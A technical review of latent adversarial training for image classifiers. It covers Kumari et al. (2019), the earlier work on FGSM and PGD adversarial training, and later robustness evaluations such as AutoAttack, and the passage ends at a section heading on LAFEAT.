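# Latent adversarial training for image classifiers: Kumari et al. (2019) and what followed

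## Adversarial training and the first attempts to perturb hidden layers, 2013 to 2018

Latent adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. An image classifier passes pixel values through a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, until the last layer produces a score for every possible label. In latent adversarial training, an adversary, in practice a short optimisation routine, shifts the numbers at one of the middle layers to cause a wrong label, and the training procedure then adjusts the network to give the right label anyway. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) introduced the method under that name in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, after finding that classifiers trained to resist changes to their input pixels could still be fooled easily by changing the numbers at their middle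 layers. The idea of perturbing these layers dates back to the first work on adversarial examples, and results over the next five years conflicted.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a label of their choosing, and found one for every image they tried. Changes too faint to notice made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a set of unrelated photographs "ostrich". Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong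 reduced accuracy to zero. The OECD, summarising a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, lists stop signs misread as speed-limit signs among the real-world failures.

To compare attacks and defences fairly, researchers fix a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. For images they usually measure it in the maximum norm, which means that no pixel value may change by more than ε, though all of them may change at once. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and most papers divide them by 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight brightness levels, for example from 100 to anywhere between 92 and 108.

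Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that small changes to each pixel can have a large effect because they add up. A unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with an average weight size of only 0.01, a shift of 8/255 in every value raises the sum by nearly 1. For larger images, the same shift per pixel has a larger total effect.

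This account led them to a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training a network already involves a loss, a number that measures how wrong the answer is, and a gradient, which gives the direction in which each quantity would have to move to raise that loss. FGSM takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel by the full budget in one step:

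$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The pixel at 100/255 moves in one step to either 92/255 or 108/255. With a much larger budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, FGSM made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test images. The first practical form of adversarial training used a loss that weighted clean and FGSM images equally, and made new FGSM images as the weights changed. Training the same kind of network this way reduced the error to 17.9%.

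### Projected gradient descent and the min-max objective

A single step is crude, because the gradient describes the loss only close to the starting image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The step size is α, and Π moves any pixel that has left its permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this the standard attack. They trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255, starting each attack from a random point inside the budget.

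Suppose the random start moves the pixel in the earlier example from 100/255 to 103/255. The gradient's sign is positive, so the next two steps move the pixel to 105/255 and then 107/255. The third step would move it to 109/255, which is out of bounds, so clipping returns it to 108/255. It stays there while the sign remains positive. But the other pixels are changing too, which can flip the sign. If it has flipped by the fifth step, the pixel moves back to 106/255, a correction that FGSM can't make with its single step.

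Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the change δ within the budget that does the most harm. The outer minimum is training, which chooses weights to keep the average loss low under that worst change. In practice, each training step runs PGD on the current batch of images, then updates the weights on the perturbed images as though they were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem implies that this update goes in the right direction if PGD has found the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, so the support for the procedure is experimental.

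The main worry is that PGD might miss a much more damaging change within the budget, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different places, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their wide CIFAR-10 network, trained against PGD, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Networks trained only on FGSM images at large budgets had no resistance to PGD. They had overfitted to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces, which is one reason to distrust any defence tested only against FGSM.

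An accuracy of 46% was the standard to beat in 2019 because nearly every other defence had been broken. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented by their inventors as safe against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven worked by obscuring the gradient, for example by adding randomness or an operation with no usable derivative. This left PGD with no useful gradient to follow, but the adversarial examples still existed. Attacks that worked around the obstruction broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, reducing several to 0% accuracy. The PGD-trained network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the attacks did not invalidate the claims made for it. *Fast is better than free* (2020) still described PGD training as empirically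 robust.

The main drawback of adversarial training was the computation it required, since seven attack steps add seven forward and backward passes through the network to every update. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, called the standard version impractical on large datasets such as ImageNet. They reused gradients from the weight updates to get comparable robustness 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods.

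### Attacking from the middle

Any layer between input and output is a latent layer, or hidden layer, and the values it produces for a given image are its activations. Cutting the network after layer i gives two parts. The part before the cut, $h_i$, turns the image into activations. The part after it, the sub-network $g_i$, turns those activations into scores. The whole network is then

$$f(x) = g_i(h_i(x))$$

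An adversary at layer i leaves the image unchanged and searches for a δ that makes the output $g_i(h_i(x) + \delta)$ incorrect. PGD works as before, but perturbs activations instead of pixels. When i = 0, $h_0$ is the identity and the attack is the ordinary one on the input.

Activations lack the fixed scale of pixels, so a perturbation budget of 8/255 has no obvious equivalent at a hidden layer. Some perturbed activations may also not correspond to any image. An attacker who controls only the image cannot set activations directly, so latent attacks on image classifiers are mainly useful for training and diagnosis.

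The first part of the network can also magnify a small disturbance. Szegedy and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which each of eight layers in AlexNet could stretch a change in its input. The factors ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. This is only an upper bound, because a real disturbance need not lie in the direction that each layer stretches most, and Szegedy and colleagues warned that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist. But the bound does allow a change too small to see in the pixels to become a large one in later layers.

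### Early results that pointed both ways

Szegedy and colleagues tried training against hidden-layer perturbations in 2013. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, and kept a separate pool of adversarial examples for each layer, regularly replacing some of them. They used the examples made for one layer's outputs to train all the layers above it. Test error on clean digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% for carefully applied dropout, which switches off random units during training. They saw improvement only when they made examples for each layer's outputs, and those for the higher layers seemed "significantly more useful" than those for the input or lower layers. They presented this as an initial observation and planned a systematic comparison. They did not report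 whether the network also became harder to fool.

A year later Goodfellow and colleagues called the evidence on hidden layers "inconsistent". The 2013 network had used sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded. In networks with unbounded activations, they found that training against hidden-layer perturbations made the activations very large. If every activation at a layer is multiplied by 100 and the next layer's weights are divided by 100, the network computes the same function, but a perturbation of fixed size has a hundredth of the effect. Training can therefore lower the loss without teaching the network anything useful. They tried rotating the activations, which prevents this, but it helped much less than perturbing the input. Perturbing the final hidden layer caused underfitting, because the single layer above it is too simple to learn to resist the perturbations. They concluded that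 it is usually better to perturb the input, and the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) repeated this advice.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, came closest to the later method. They divided the network into a representation part and a classification part, corresponding to $h_i$ and $g_i$, and wrote a min-max objective that perturbed the representation passed between them. Training this way worked less well than perturbing the input. Under one of their attacks, a small digit-classification network reached 86.7% accuracy after training against input perturbations, 67.3% after training against representation perturbations, and 20.1% after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the network trained against representation perturbations scored 60.4% under attack, below the 74.7% of a network with the same normalisation of activations but no adversarial training.

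Huang and colleagues noticed that this happened because, in the networks they had trained, a small change to the image became a much larger one at the representation layer. Their objective made $g_i$ robust to perturbations of a fixed size but did not stop $h_i$ from producing larger ones. They left this problem open. It suggests that adversarial training on a hidden layer needs to be combined with adversarial training on the input.

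### Layerwise adversarial training

In 2018 Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues, in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, returned to the original purpose of improving accuracy on clean images, this time in much deeper networks. Szegedy's scheme of separate pools was far too slow for these networks. The new method adds almost no computation because it reuses gradients that training computes anyway.

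When a batch of images passes backward through the network, each chosen layer stores the sign of the gradient that reaches it. When the next batch comes forward, the layer adds those stored signs, times a small ε, to its activations:

$$\tilde{x}_c^{\,t} = x_c^t + \varepsilon \cdot r_c^t, \qquad r_c^{t+1} = \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_c L^t)$$

Here c is the layer, t is the batch, and $r_c$ is the stored signs. The backward pass of the new batch then overwrites these signs. The scale of ε varies by layer with the range of the gradients, and the method adds no perturbations at test time. Unlike PGD, it has no inner search. Each image receives the perturbation computed for the image in the same position in the previous batch, which is usually from another class. The method depends on that mismatch, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that ordinary random shuffling provided enough of it.

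The gains in clean accuracy (in per cent) were consistent across networks. CIFAR-100 is a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Network | Dataset | Without perturbation | With layerwise perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | 92.1 | 92.65 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 90.27 | 91.1 |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 91.53 | 94.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 96.00 | 96.38 |
| VGG | CIFAR-100 | 69.8 | 72.3 |
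| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 64.0 | 66.9 |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100 | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 80.75 | 82.9 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.1 | 59.2 |

The WideResNet rows differ slightly from the others because their baselines are previously published figures and their new runs mixed the clean loss with the perturbed one. A further experiment supported the 2013 hunch about higher layers. Perturbing only the earliest layers of a VGG network raised its accuracy from 89.4% to 89.5%, while extending the perturbations to the deep layers raised it to 91.3%.

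Robustness was a by-product of the layerwise method, and the evidence for it is thin. Under the strongest FGSM attack that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tried, an undefended network kept 34.7% accuracy, the layerwise method 68.4%, and ordinary FGSM training on the input 77.1%. On clean images, the layerwise method did better than input training, with 91.2% accuracy against 88.7%, and they suggested a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. They did not test against PGD. Given what Mądry and colleagues had found about FGSM-trained networks, the 68.4% is weak evidence of how the method would perform against a stronger attack.

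The borrowed gradients may not be adversarial, since a gradient that raises the loss on a picture of a cat won't necessarily cause an error on the next picture, of a truck. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues checked this on a small network and found that the stored gradients cut its accuracy from 92.4% to 21.7% when applied at every layer, but had almost no effect when applied to the input alone. You, Ye and colleagues (2018) remained doubtful in *Adversarial Noise Layer*. In a digit network, they found that gradients from two images of the same class were closely aligned (a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical directions), while those from different classes were nearly unrelated.

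Their alternative takes the gradient from the current batch, which requires a second pass and nearly doubles the time per round of training, from 14.26 to 27.57 seconds. A faster version stores gradients by class and takes 15.83 seconds. They also scaled the noise to the spread of each layer's activations, which incidentally prevents the network from making the noise negligible by enlarging its activations, a problem Goodfellow and colleagues had met. On ResNet-56 and CIFAR-10 they reported an error of 5.35%, against 5.90% for the layerwise method. But the 5.90% matches the published 2018 result exactly, and those earlier runs used only flipping, while You and colleagues also used random cropping, so the cropping may account for some of the gap. You and colleagues also shortened "layerwise adversarial training" to LAT, the abbreviation that Kumari and colleagues gave a year later to a different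 method with a different aim.

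## The 2019 paper: measuring weak latent layers and fine-tuning against them

Kumari and colleagues started with networks that already resisted attacks on their pixels. For CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, they reused the network designs and PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, and they added three more image datasets. They measured how easily an adversary could change a network's answer by altering the activations at one of its middle layers, and found the networks much more vulnerable to this than to attacks on the input. A few extra rounds of training against this weakness also raised accuracy under ordinary pixel attacks, by almost seven percentage points on CIFAR-10.

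### Measuring the latent layers

Kumari and colleagues derived the budget for the latent attack from pixel attacks. They attacked the test images in the usual way, recorded how far the activations at layer i moved as a result, and averaged over the images:

$$\varepsilon_i \propto \mathrm{Mean}_{x \in \mathrm{test}} \, \|h_i(x) - h_i(x^{adv})\|_\infty$$

The double bars with the ∞ sign mean the largest change in any one activation. Suppose a pixel attack causes a largest change of 0.3 for one image and 0.5 for another. The average is 0.4, so the latent adversary may move every activation at that layer by up to 0.4. This gives it more freedom than a pixel attack, which moves most activations by less than the maximum and can't set their directions independently.

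In their first version (May 2019), Kumari and colleagues used an equals sign in this formula. The revised version has the proportionality sign but doesn't state the constant, so the exact budgets are uncertain. This matters because a larger budget makes any sub-network look weaker.

With the budgets set, they ran PGD on each sub-network $g_i$. The sub-networks were less accurate under attack than the whole network, and they reported the same trend on every dataset. Accuracy generally fell with depth and then recovered in the last few layers, a pattern they called "peculiar" and did not explain. They had sampled layers evenly through each network, so the number in a label such as $g_{11}$ is a position in that sample, not the layer's number in the network. The deepest layer they tested was the one just before the final scores.

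They also estimated Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input, so a low value means a steady function. Since only small changes around real images matter here, they used a local version:

$$L_f(x_i) = \max_{x_j \in B_\varepsilon(x_i)} \frac{\|f(x_j) - f(x_i)\|}{\|x_j - x_i\|}$$

Here $B_\varepsilon(x_i)$ is the set of points close to $x_i$. The approach came from *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, in which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) studied whether explanations of a model's predictions stay stable when the input changes slightly. They used an optimiser to search for the nearby point with the largest ratio. Kumari and colleagues added noise to the input instead, to save computation. This probably underestimates the true values, because random noise seldom points in the most damaging direction.

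By this estimate, the whole network was less sensitive after adversarial training than after ordinary training. The sub-networks showed no such pattern, so adversarial training apparently did not reliably make the later layers less sensitive.

### Why a robust network can contain a fragile part

The Lipschitz constants of the two parts limit that of the whole:

$$L_f \le L_g \cdot L_h$$

If both parts are steady, the whole network is too. Kumari and colleagues first concluded from this that robust sub-networks help make the entire network robust. In the revised version, they added that the converse need not hold. A robust network can have a very fragile $g_i$ if the earlier layers never produce the activations that would expose it.

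As an illustration, take an invented network with one input and two activations:

$$h(x) = (x, x), \qquad g(z) = z_1 + 10(z_1 - z_2)$$

The sign of the output decides the class. Both activations equal x, so the bracket is zero and the network returns x. At x = 1 the output is 1, and an input change of 0.1 can lower it to 0.9, which leaves the class unchanged. That change moves both activations by 0.1, so with a constant of 1 the latent budget is also 0.1.

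The latent adversary can lower the first activation to 0.9 and raise the second to 1.1. The output becomes 0.9 + 10 × (−0.2) = −1.1, a change of 2.1 that flips the class. But no input produces the pair (0.9, 1.1), because the two activations are always equal. In the maximum norm, $L_h$ is 1 and $L_g$ is 21, so the inequality gives an upper bound of 21 on the whole network's constant, whose true value is 1.

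Training against this latent attack would shrink the factor of 10 and make g much more robust, but it wouldn't make the whole network more robust, because the network outputs x whatever the factor is. So low accuracy at a latent layer doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the layer through the image, or that repairing it would help, and only a test with pixel attacks can show whether either is true.

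Researchers who try to prove networks robust face a similar difficulty. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) enclosed the activations that a bounded input change can reach in a larger region that is easier to work with. Their method is guaranteed to flag every adversarial example, but it may also flag harmless images, because the region contains activations that no permitted input change produces. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) reports that strong latent adversarial examples are easy to find when such a region is too loose. The budget $\varepsilon_i$ defines a loose region of this kind, and some of the weakness that Kumari and colleagues measured may lie in parts of it that no image reaches. Their Latent Attack, which tries to turn latent weaknesses into pixel changes, performed about as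 well as PGD.

### The fine-tuning algorithm

Goodfellow and colleagues had found that a network can make a fixed perturbation harmless by inflating its activations. Recomputing the budget from the activations prevents this, because inflating all the activations together raises the budget in proportion. Suppose training multiplies both activations in the invented network by 100 and divides the result of g by 100. An input change of 0.1 now moves the activations by 10, so the latent budget rises from 0.1 to 10, and the latent attack still moves the output by 2.1. The budget shrinks if the early layers react less to attacked images, but that is a real improvement in robustness.

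Latent adversarial training therefore recalculates the budget at every step. It starts from an adversarially trained network and a chosen layer m, and repeats the following for each batch of images:

1. Run PGD on the images, and compute the loss on the perturbed images, $J_{adv}$.
2. Pass the clean images through $h_m$ to get their activations.
3. Set ε from the distance between the activations of the clean and the attacked images.
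4. Run PGD on the clean images' activations, within ε, and compute the loss that results, $J_{latentAdv}$.
5. Combine the two losses with a weight ω between 0 and 1.
6. Update the network's weights to lower the combined loss.

The combined loss is

$$J = \omega \, J_{adv} + (1 - \omega) \, J_{latentAdv}$$

The formula for $\varepsilon_i$ averages over the test set, but in the algorithm Kumari and colleagues computed ε for the current batch, presumably by averaging over its images. Each image enters the loss twice, once with only its pixels changed and once with only its activations changed. Keeping the pixel loss addresses the problem that Huang and colleagues left open, because it penalises the early layers for any magnification that leads to a wrong label.

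The weight ω is harder to interpret because the paper's pseudocode and text seem to disagree about which loss it multiplies. Kumari and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best, which in the pseudocode puts 20% of the weight on the pixel loss and 80% on the latent loss. Yet they wrote that robustness increases with ω and then levels off, while clean accuracy begins to suffer. In the pseudocode, ω = 1 removes the latent loss and leaves ordinary adversarial training, which scored about 47% on CIFAR-10 under attack, compared with about 54% for the full method. Robustness should therefore drop as ω approaches 1. Their description would fit better if ω multiplied the latent loss, but then 0.2 would give that loss only 20% of the weight. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the released code, because the ratio of the weights differs by a factor of 16 between the two readings.

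### Results on five datasets

Kumari and colleagues compared latent adversarial training (LAT) with two alternatives, each with the same number of passes over the training data. One continued ordinary adversarial training (AT). The other, feature noise training (FNT), used LAT's algorithm but replaced the latent attack with random Gaussian noise. Fine-tuning lasted one pass for SVHN (photographs of house numbers), five for CIFAR-100 and two for the other datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broader ones, such as dogs, birds and insects.

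The pixel budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets. The shorter PGD attack had 40 steps on MNIST, 8 on Restricted ImageNet and 10 elsewhere. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Dataset | Test | AT | FNT | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Shorter PGD | 47.12 | 46.99 | 53.84 |
| | 100-step PGD | 46.19 | 46.41 | 53.04 |
| | Clean images | 87.27 | 87.31 | 87.80 |
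| CIFAR-100 | Shorter PGD | 22.72 | 22.44 | 27.03 |
| | 100-step PGD | 22.21 | 21.86 | 26.41 |
| | Clean images | 60.38 | 60.27 | 60.94 |
| SVHN | Shorter PGD | 54.58 | 54.69 | 60.23 |
| | 100-step PGD | 53.52 | 53.96 | 59.97 |
| | Clean images | 91.88 | 92.45 | 91.65 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Shorter PGD | 17.52 | 18.81 | 22.00 |
| | 100-step PGD | 16.04 | 17.32 | 20.11 |
| | Clean images | 91.83 | 91.59 | 89.86 |
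| MNIST | Shorter PGD | 93.75 | 93.59 | 94.21 |
| | 100-step PGD | 92.92 | 92.16 | 93.31 |
| | Clean images | 98.40 | 98.28 | 98.38 |

On CIFAR-10, LAT raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 46.19% to 53.04%. Further ordinary adversarial training had hardly any effect, since the network had scored 47.04% under the shorter attack before any fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, LAT gained between 4 and 6.5 percentage points under the longer attack. Because these attacks change pixels, the results answer the doubt raised by the invented network. On these datasets, training the later layers against latent attacks did make the whole network harder for PGD to fool.

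The gain on MNIST is too small to mean much. LAT beat ordinary adversarial training by 0.39 points under the longer attack, less than the 0.76-point difference between the two baselines.

Kumari and colleagues report an 8% gain on SVHN in the text, but the gain in their table is 5.65 percentage points under the shorter attack and 6.45 under the longer one. They may have been comparing LAT with the network before fine-tuning, whose accuracy under attack they did not report.

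They also reported a minor improvement in accuracy on clean images, but compared with further adversarial training, this holds only for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On SVHN, LAT raised clean accuracy from 91.13% to 91.65%, while further adversarial training raised it to 91.88%. On Restricted ImageNet, LAT lowered it from 91.65% to 89.86%, while further adversarial training raised it to 91.83%.

Even the small gains on CIFAR are unusual, because making a network more robust normally lowers its clean accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this conflict may be fundamental. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, clean accuracy fell from 92.20% with ordinary training to 86.54% with adversarial training at a budget of 4/255, and to 79.57% at 8/255. LAT improved both robustness and clean accuracy, but it recovered only a small part of the clean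 accuracy lost to adversarial training. Kumari and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 95.01% on clean images with ordinary training, about seven points more than after LAT.

The low scores on Restricted ImageNet may come from testing the network on much larger perturbations than it was trained on. Tsipras and colleagues, who introduced the dataset, trained and tested with a budget of 0.005. Kumari and colleagues tested at 8/255 (about 0.031), roughly six times as large, but may have started from a network trained at the smaller budget, which would fit its high clean accuracy.

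The comparison also favours LAT in two ways. Each LAT step includes a second attack, so LAT uses more computation than ordinary adversarial training for the same number of passes. The table also gives LAT's results for the best layer on each dataset: $g_{11}$ for CIFAR-10, $g_{10}$ for SVHN, $g_7$ for CIFAR-100 and Restricted ImageNet, and $g_2$ for MNIST. Kumari and colleagues did not describe a separate set of images for choosing the layer. If they chose it by test results, LAT's scores are somewhat too high compared with those of ordinary adversarial training, which involves no choice of layer.

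### Which parts of the method matter

Further experiments suggest that the choice of layer explains little of the gain on CIFAR-10. When Kumari and colleagues picked one of $g_5$, $g_7$, $g_9$ and $g_{11}$ at random at each training step, the network reached 53.50% accuracy under attack, almost the same as the 53.84% for $g_{11}$ alone. Its clean accuracy was 87.31%, half a point lower.

When they fixed a single layer throughout training, results improved with deeper layers up to a point, then got worse. They linked this to their earlier finding that sub-networks became weaker with depth and then recovered near the end. On this account, training helps most where the sub-network is weakest. This also fits the poor results at the final hidden layer reported by Goodfellow and colleagues, who explained them differently. LAT also made most of the other sub-networks more robust, including ones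 it had not directly trained.

The strength of the latent attack mattered much more than the exact layer. With random noise at the latent layer, the CIFAR-10 network scored 46.99% under the shorter attack, no better than with ordinary adversarial training. It scored 48.83% with single-step FGSM and 53.84% with PGD. The failure of noise fits what Goodfellow and colleagues found in their experiments on pixels. They explained that random noise is on average unrelated to any particular direction, so it often barely changes the output and gives the network nothing difficult to learn. Their digit networks trained with noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM images.

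The type of budget mattered less. Kumari and colleagues tried limiting the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of its squared components) instead of limiting each activation separately. They reported 88.02% adversarial accuracy and 53.46% clean accuracy, but they must have swapped the two figures, since a network would hardly do so much better on attacked images than on clean ones. With the figures switched back, the results are very close to those of the standard method.

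Kumari and colleagues also tested the network with black-box attacks, which use only its outputs, not its gradients. These attacks help check for the obscured gradients that Athalye and colleagues had found in other defences. The first version of the paper gives results for two such attacks at a larger budget of 12/255. Under the bandit attack, which estimates the gradient from repeated queries, the LAT network scored 35.37% and the ordinary adversarially trained network 25.64%. Under SPSA, which estimates it from random small changes to the image, the scores were 51.55% and 46.65%.

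LAT's advantage therefore does not depend entirely on PGD's access to gradients. But SPSA at 12/255 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy only about as much as PGD did at 8/255, so SPSA as run in the paper was a fairly weak attack. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks published in 2020, provided a more demanding test.

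## Stronger tests and faster variants in vision, 2020 to 2021

Kumari and colleagues had tested their networks mainly with PGD, which often overstates robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran their AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the published figure for all but one network, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. The CIFAR-10 network trained with LAT did fairly well, with an accuracy of 49.12%, 3.92 points below its published figure.

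### How AutoAttack improves on PGD

Croce and Hein traced many of PGD's failures to two causes, one of which is its fixed step size. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, begins with steps twice as large as the budget and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

The other cause is cross-entropy, the usual training loss. When a network is very confident of the right label, the gradient of this loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can produce this effect without changing any of its answers. Croce and Hein therefore added a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which such rescaling does not affect:

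$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\mathrm{wrong}} - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score for the right label, $z_{\mathrm{wrong}}$ is the highest score among the wrong labels, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the right label scores 6 and the next two score 4 and 1, the loss is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −200/500, so the loss doesn't change.

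AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and once with a version of DLR that pushes the image towards nine wrong labels in turn. Its third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, so it needs the network's scores but not its gradients.

The results below compare the LAT network with the one released by Mądry and colleagues, which has the same architecture. All figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly at a budget of 8/255.

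| Attack | Mądry network | LAT network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published PGD result | 47.04 | 53.04 | 6.00 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75 | 51.80 | 7.05 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 44.28 | 49.15 | 4.87 |
| FAB | 44.75 | 49.54 | 4.79 |
| Square Attack | 53.10 | 58.20 | 5.10 |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 44.04 | 49.12 | 5.08 |

LAT kept about five of its six points of advantage under the stronger tests. Its lead is largest under cross-entropy Auto-PGD, the attack most like the one used in LAT training, so a small part of the gain was probably specific to that kind of attack. The rest can't be due to obscured gradients, because LAT kept a five-point lead under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

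### Overfitting as a rival explanation

Other networks in Croce and Hein's comparison did as well or better without any latent attack. A network that Engstrom and colleagues released with a software library in 2019 scored 49.25%, and one from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) scored 53.42%. Both came from ordinary adversarial training on pixels, though Rice and colleagues stopped theirs early.

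They did so because they had found that adversarial training overfits badly. When they repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy on new images under 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates). By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, even though the loss on attacked training images was still going down.

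Stopping at the peak gave about the same accuracy as TRADES, a more elaborate method that had reported 56.6%. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match almost all the recent improvements on PGD training. They found the peak using test results, which risks exaggerating it. But when they used 1,000 held-out training images to choose the stopping point for a smaller network, they lost only 0.2 points.

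Overfitting may also explain LAT's gain. The Mądry network's published robust accuracy of 47.04% is close to what Rice and colleagues measured at the end of training, so Kumari and colleagues may have started from an overfitted network. If so, LAT may have restored robustness that early stopping would have preserved.

Kumari and colleagues' comparison partly addresses this. An equal amount of further adversarial training left accuracy at about 47%, so the latent attack must have raised the score, not the extra training. But more of the ordinary adversarial training would not be expected to cure overfitting. When Rice and colleagues continued training an ImageNet network that Engstrom's group had released, its accuracy under attack fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. The comparison therefore can't show whether LAT does more than counteract overfitting. Applying LAT to an early-stopped network would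 be a better test.

A further reference point comes from Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, who trained a network with seven-step PGD as a baseline for their own method. It scored 48.65% under AutoAttack. The five networks differ in design and in clean accuracy:

| Training | Architecture | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
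| AT (Mądry) | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| AT, then LAT | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 87.80 | 49.12 |
| AT (Engstrom) | ResNet-50 | 87.03 | 49.25 |
| AT with early stopping | Wide ResNet-34-20 | 85.34 | 53.42 |
| AT, seven-step baseline | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 84.86 | 48.65 |

In the names of the Wide ResNets, the first number is the depth and the second is the width. The early-stopped network is twice as wide as the LAT network, which may explain some of its lead, though Croce and Hein noted that larger networks were not always more robust. LAT has the highest clean accuracy of the five, but Engstrom's network is less than a point behind and equally robust. LAT clearly improved the network it started from, but these results give no sign that it achieved more robustness than well-run adversarial training on pixels could.

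### Latent Attack

If the middle layers of a robust network are weak, an attacker who can change only pixels might be able to exploit them. Kumari and colleagues tested this in 2019 with an algorithm they called Latent Attack, which alternates between two steps:

1. Run PGD on the activations at a chosen layer to find nearby values that produce a wrong label.
2. Change the pixels, within the pixel budget, to bring the real activations as close as possible to those values.

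The algorithm then starts again from the changed image. The second step is difficult because the first may produce values that no image can produce. In the invented network from the previous section, both activations always equal the input x. The latent adversary moves them from (1, 1) to (0.9, 1.1), and the second step searches for an input between 0.9 and 1.1 that comes close to that pair. Every input in that range is a total distance of 0.2 from the pair, so the step makes no progress and the class does not change.

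On real networks, the attack reduced accuracy to 47.46% on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.41% for 10-step PGD, and to 22.87% on CIFAR-100, compared with 23.01%. It clearly beat PGD only on MNIST, where it reduced accuracy to 90.78%, compared with 92.52% for 100-step PGD. But PGD does poorly on MNIST. Croce and Hein got their lowest scores there from Square Attack, which reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.56%, two points lower than either version of Auto-PGD did.

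Latent Attack also worked best through the earliest layers ($g_1$ on MNIST and CIFAR-100, $g_2$ on CIFAR-10), although deeper sub-networks were generally easier to fool directly. A likely reason is that activations near the input follow the pixels closely, so the attack's second step can reach more of its targets there. Changing the image gives the attacker less control over deeper layers.

### LAFEAT

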